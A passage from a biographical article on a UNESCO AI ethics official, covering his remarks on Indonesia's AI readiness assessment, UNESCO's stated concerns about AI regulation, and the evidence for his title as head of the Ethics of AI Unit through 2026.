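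In June 2025 he told The Jakarta Post that "AI is a great opportunity" and praised Indonesia for recognising it. But he also raised the gaps that the RAM had found, as Tasyarani reports. About 84 Indonesian women used the internet for every 100 men, and some 12% of women graduated in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 27% of men. He also said that the country would need nine million more technology workers by 2030. UNESCO gives the same figure in its account of the Indonesian assessment, so he was probably repeating a finding rather than making his own forecast.

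Khodeli came closest to expressing a view on regulation when he explained the RAM in Jakarta and treated whether a law exists and whether it is effective as separate questions. He does not discuss the dangers of highly capable future systems or call for a particular law in any of these remarks. That is unsurprising for an official who advises governments with very different policies.

UNESCO's own texts are blunter. The description of the 2023 panel warns of misinformation, harmful stereotypes and new kinds of cyberattack. It also says that companies had released "experimental" AI tools worldwide with little effective assessment of the ethical consequences. Gabriela Ramos, then head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector, wrote in her foreword to the RAM that self-regulation was not enough. Khodeli may agree with all of this, but the panel description is an unsigned text from the sector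 and the foreword is Ramos's, so neither should be quoted as his opinion.

### Head of the Ethics of AI Unit

Khodeli probably became head of the unit between 2023 and February 2024, when a UN News interview gave him that title. His 2023 ITU biography doesn't mention it, but the biography gives no current title at all, so he may already have held the post.

Rumah Pemilu, an Indonesian website about elections, described Khodeli in May 2024 as head of the Social and Human Sciences Unit in Jakarta, a post he had left in 2020, according to MWC Barcelona. The reporter or the organisers most likely used his old title, which people in Jakarta would have known.

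Documents from after June 2025 don't show whether Khodeli still headed the unit. UNESCO's submission of November 2025 names Lihui Xu as the contact for the Recommendation, but a head of unit can easily hand enquiries to a colleague. The unit still existed under the same name in April 2026, when Adrian James Wright spoke for it at the Georgian forum that PMCG described.

UNESCO and Saudi Arabia held the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh in mid-September 2026. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). In Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), deputy director-general Åsa Regnér speaks for UNESCO, and Khodeli is not mentioned. He could still have attended as a head of unit, since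 news reports on a meeting of ministers would seldom mention someone in that role. The last dated evidence that he held the post is Tasyarani's interview of 24 June 2025, so his post in late 2026 is unconfirmed.
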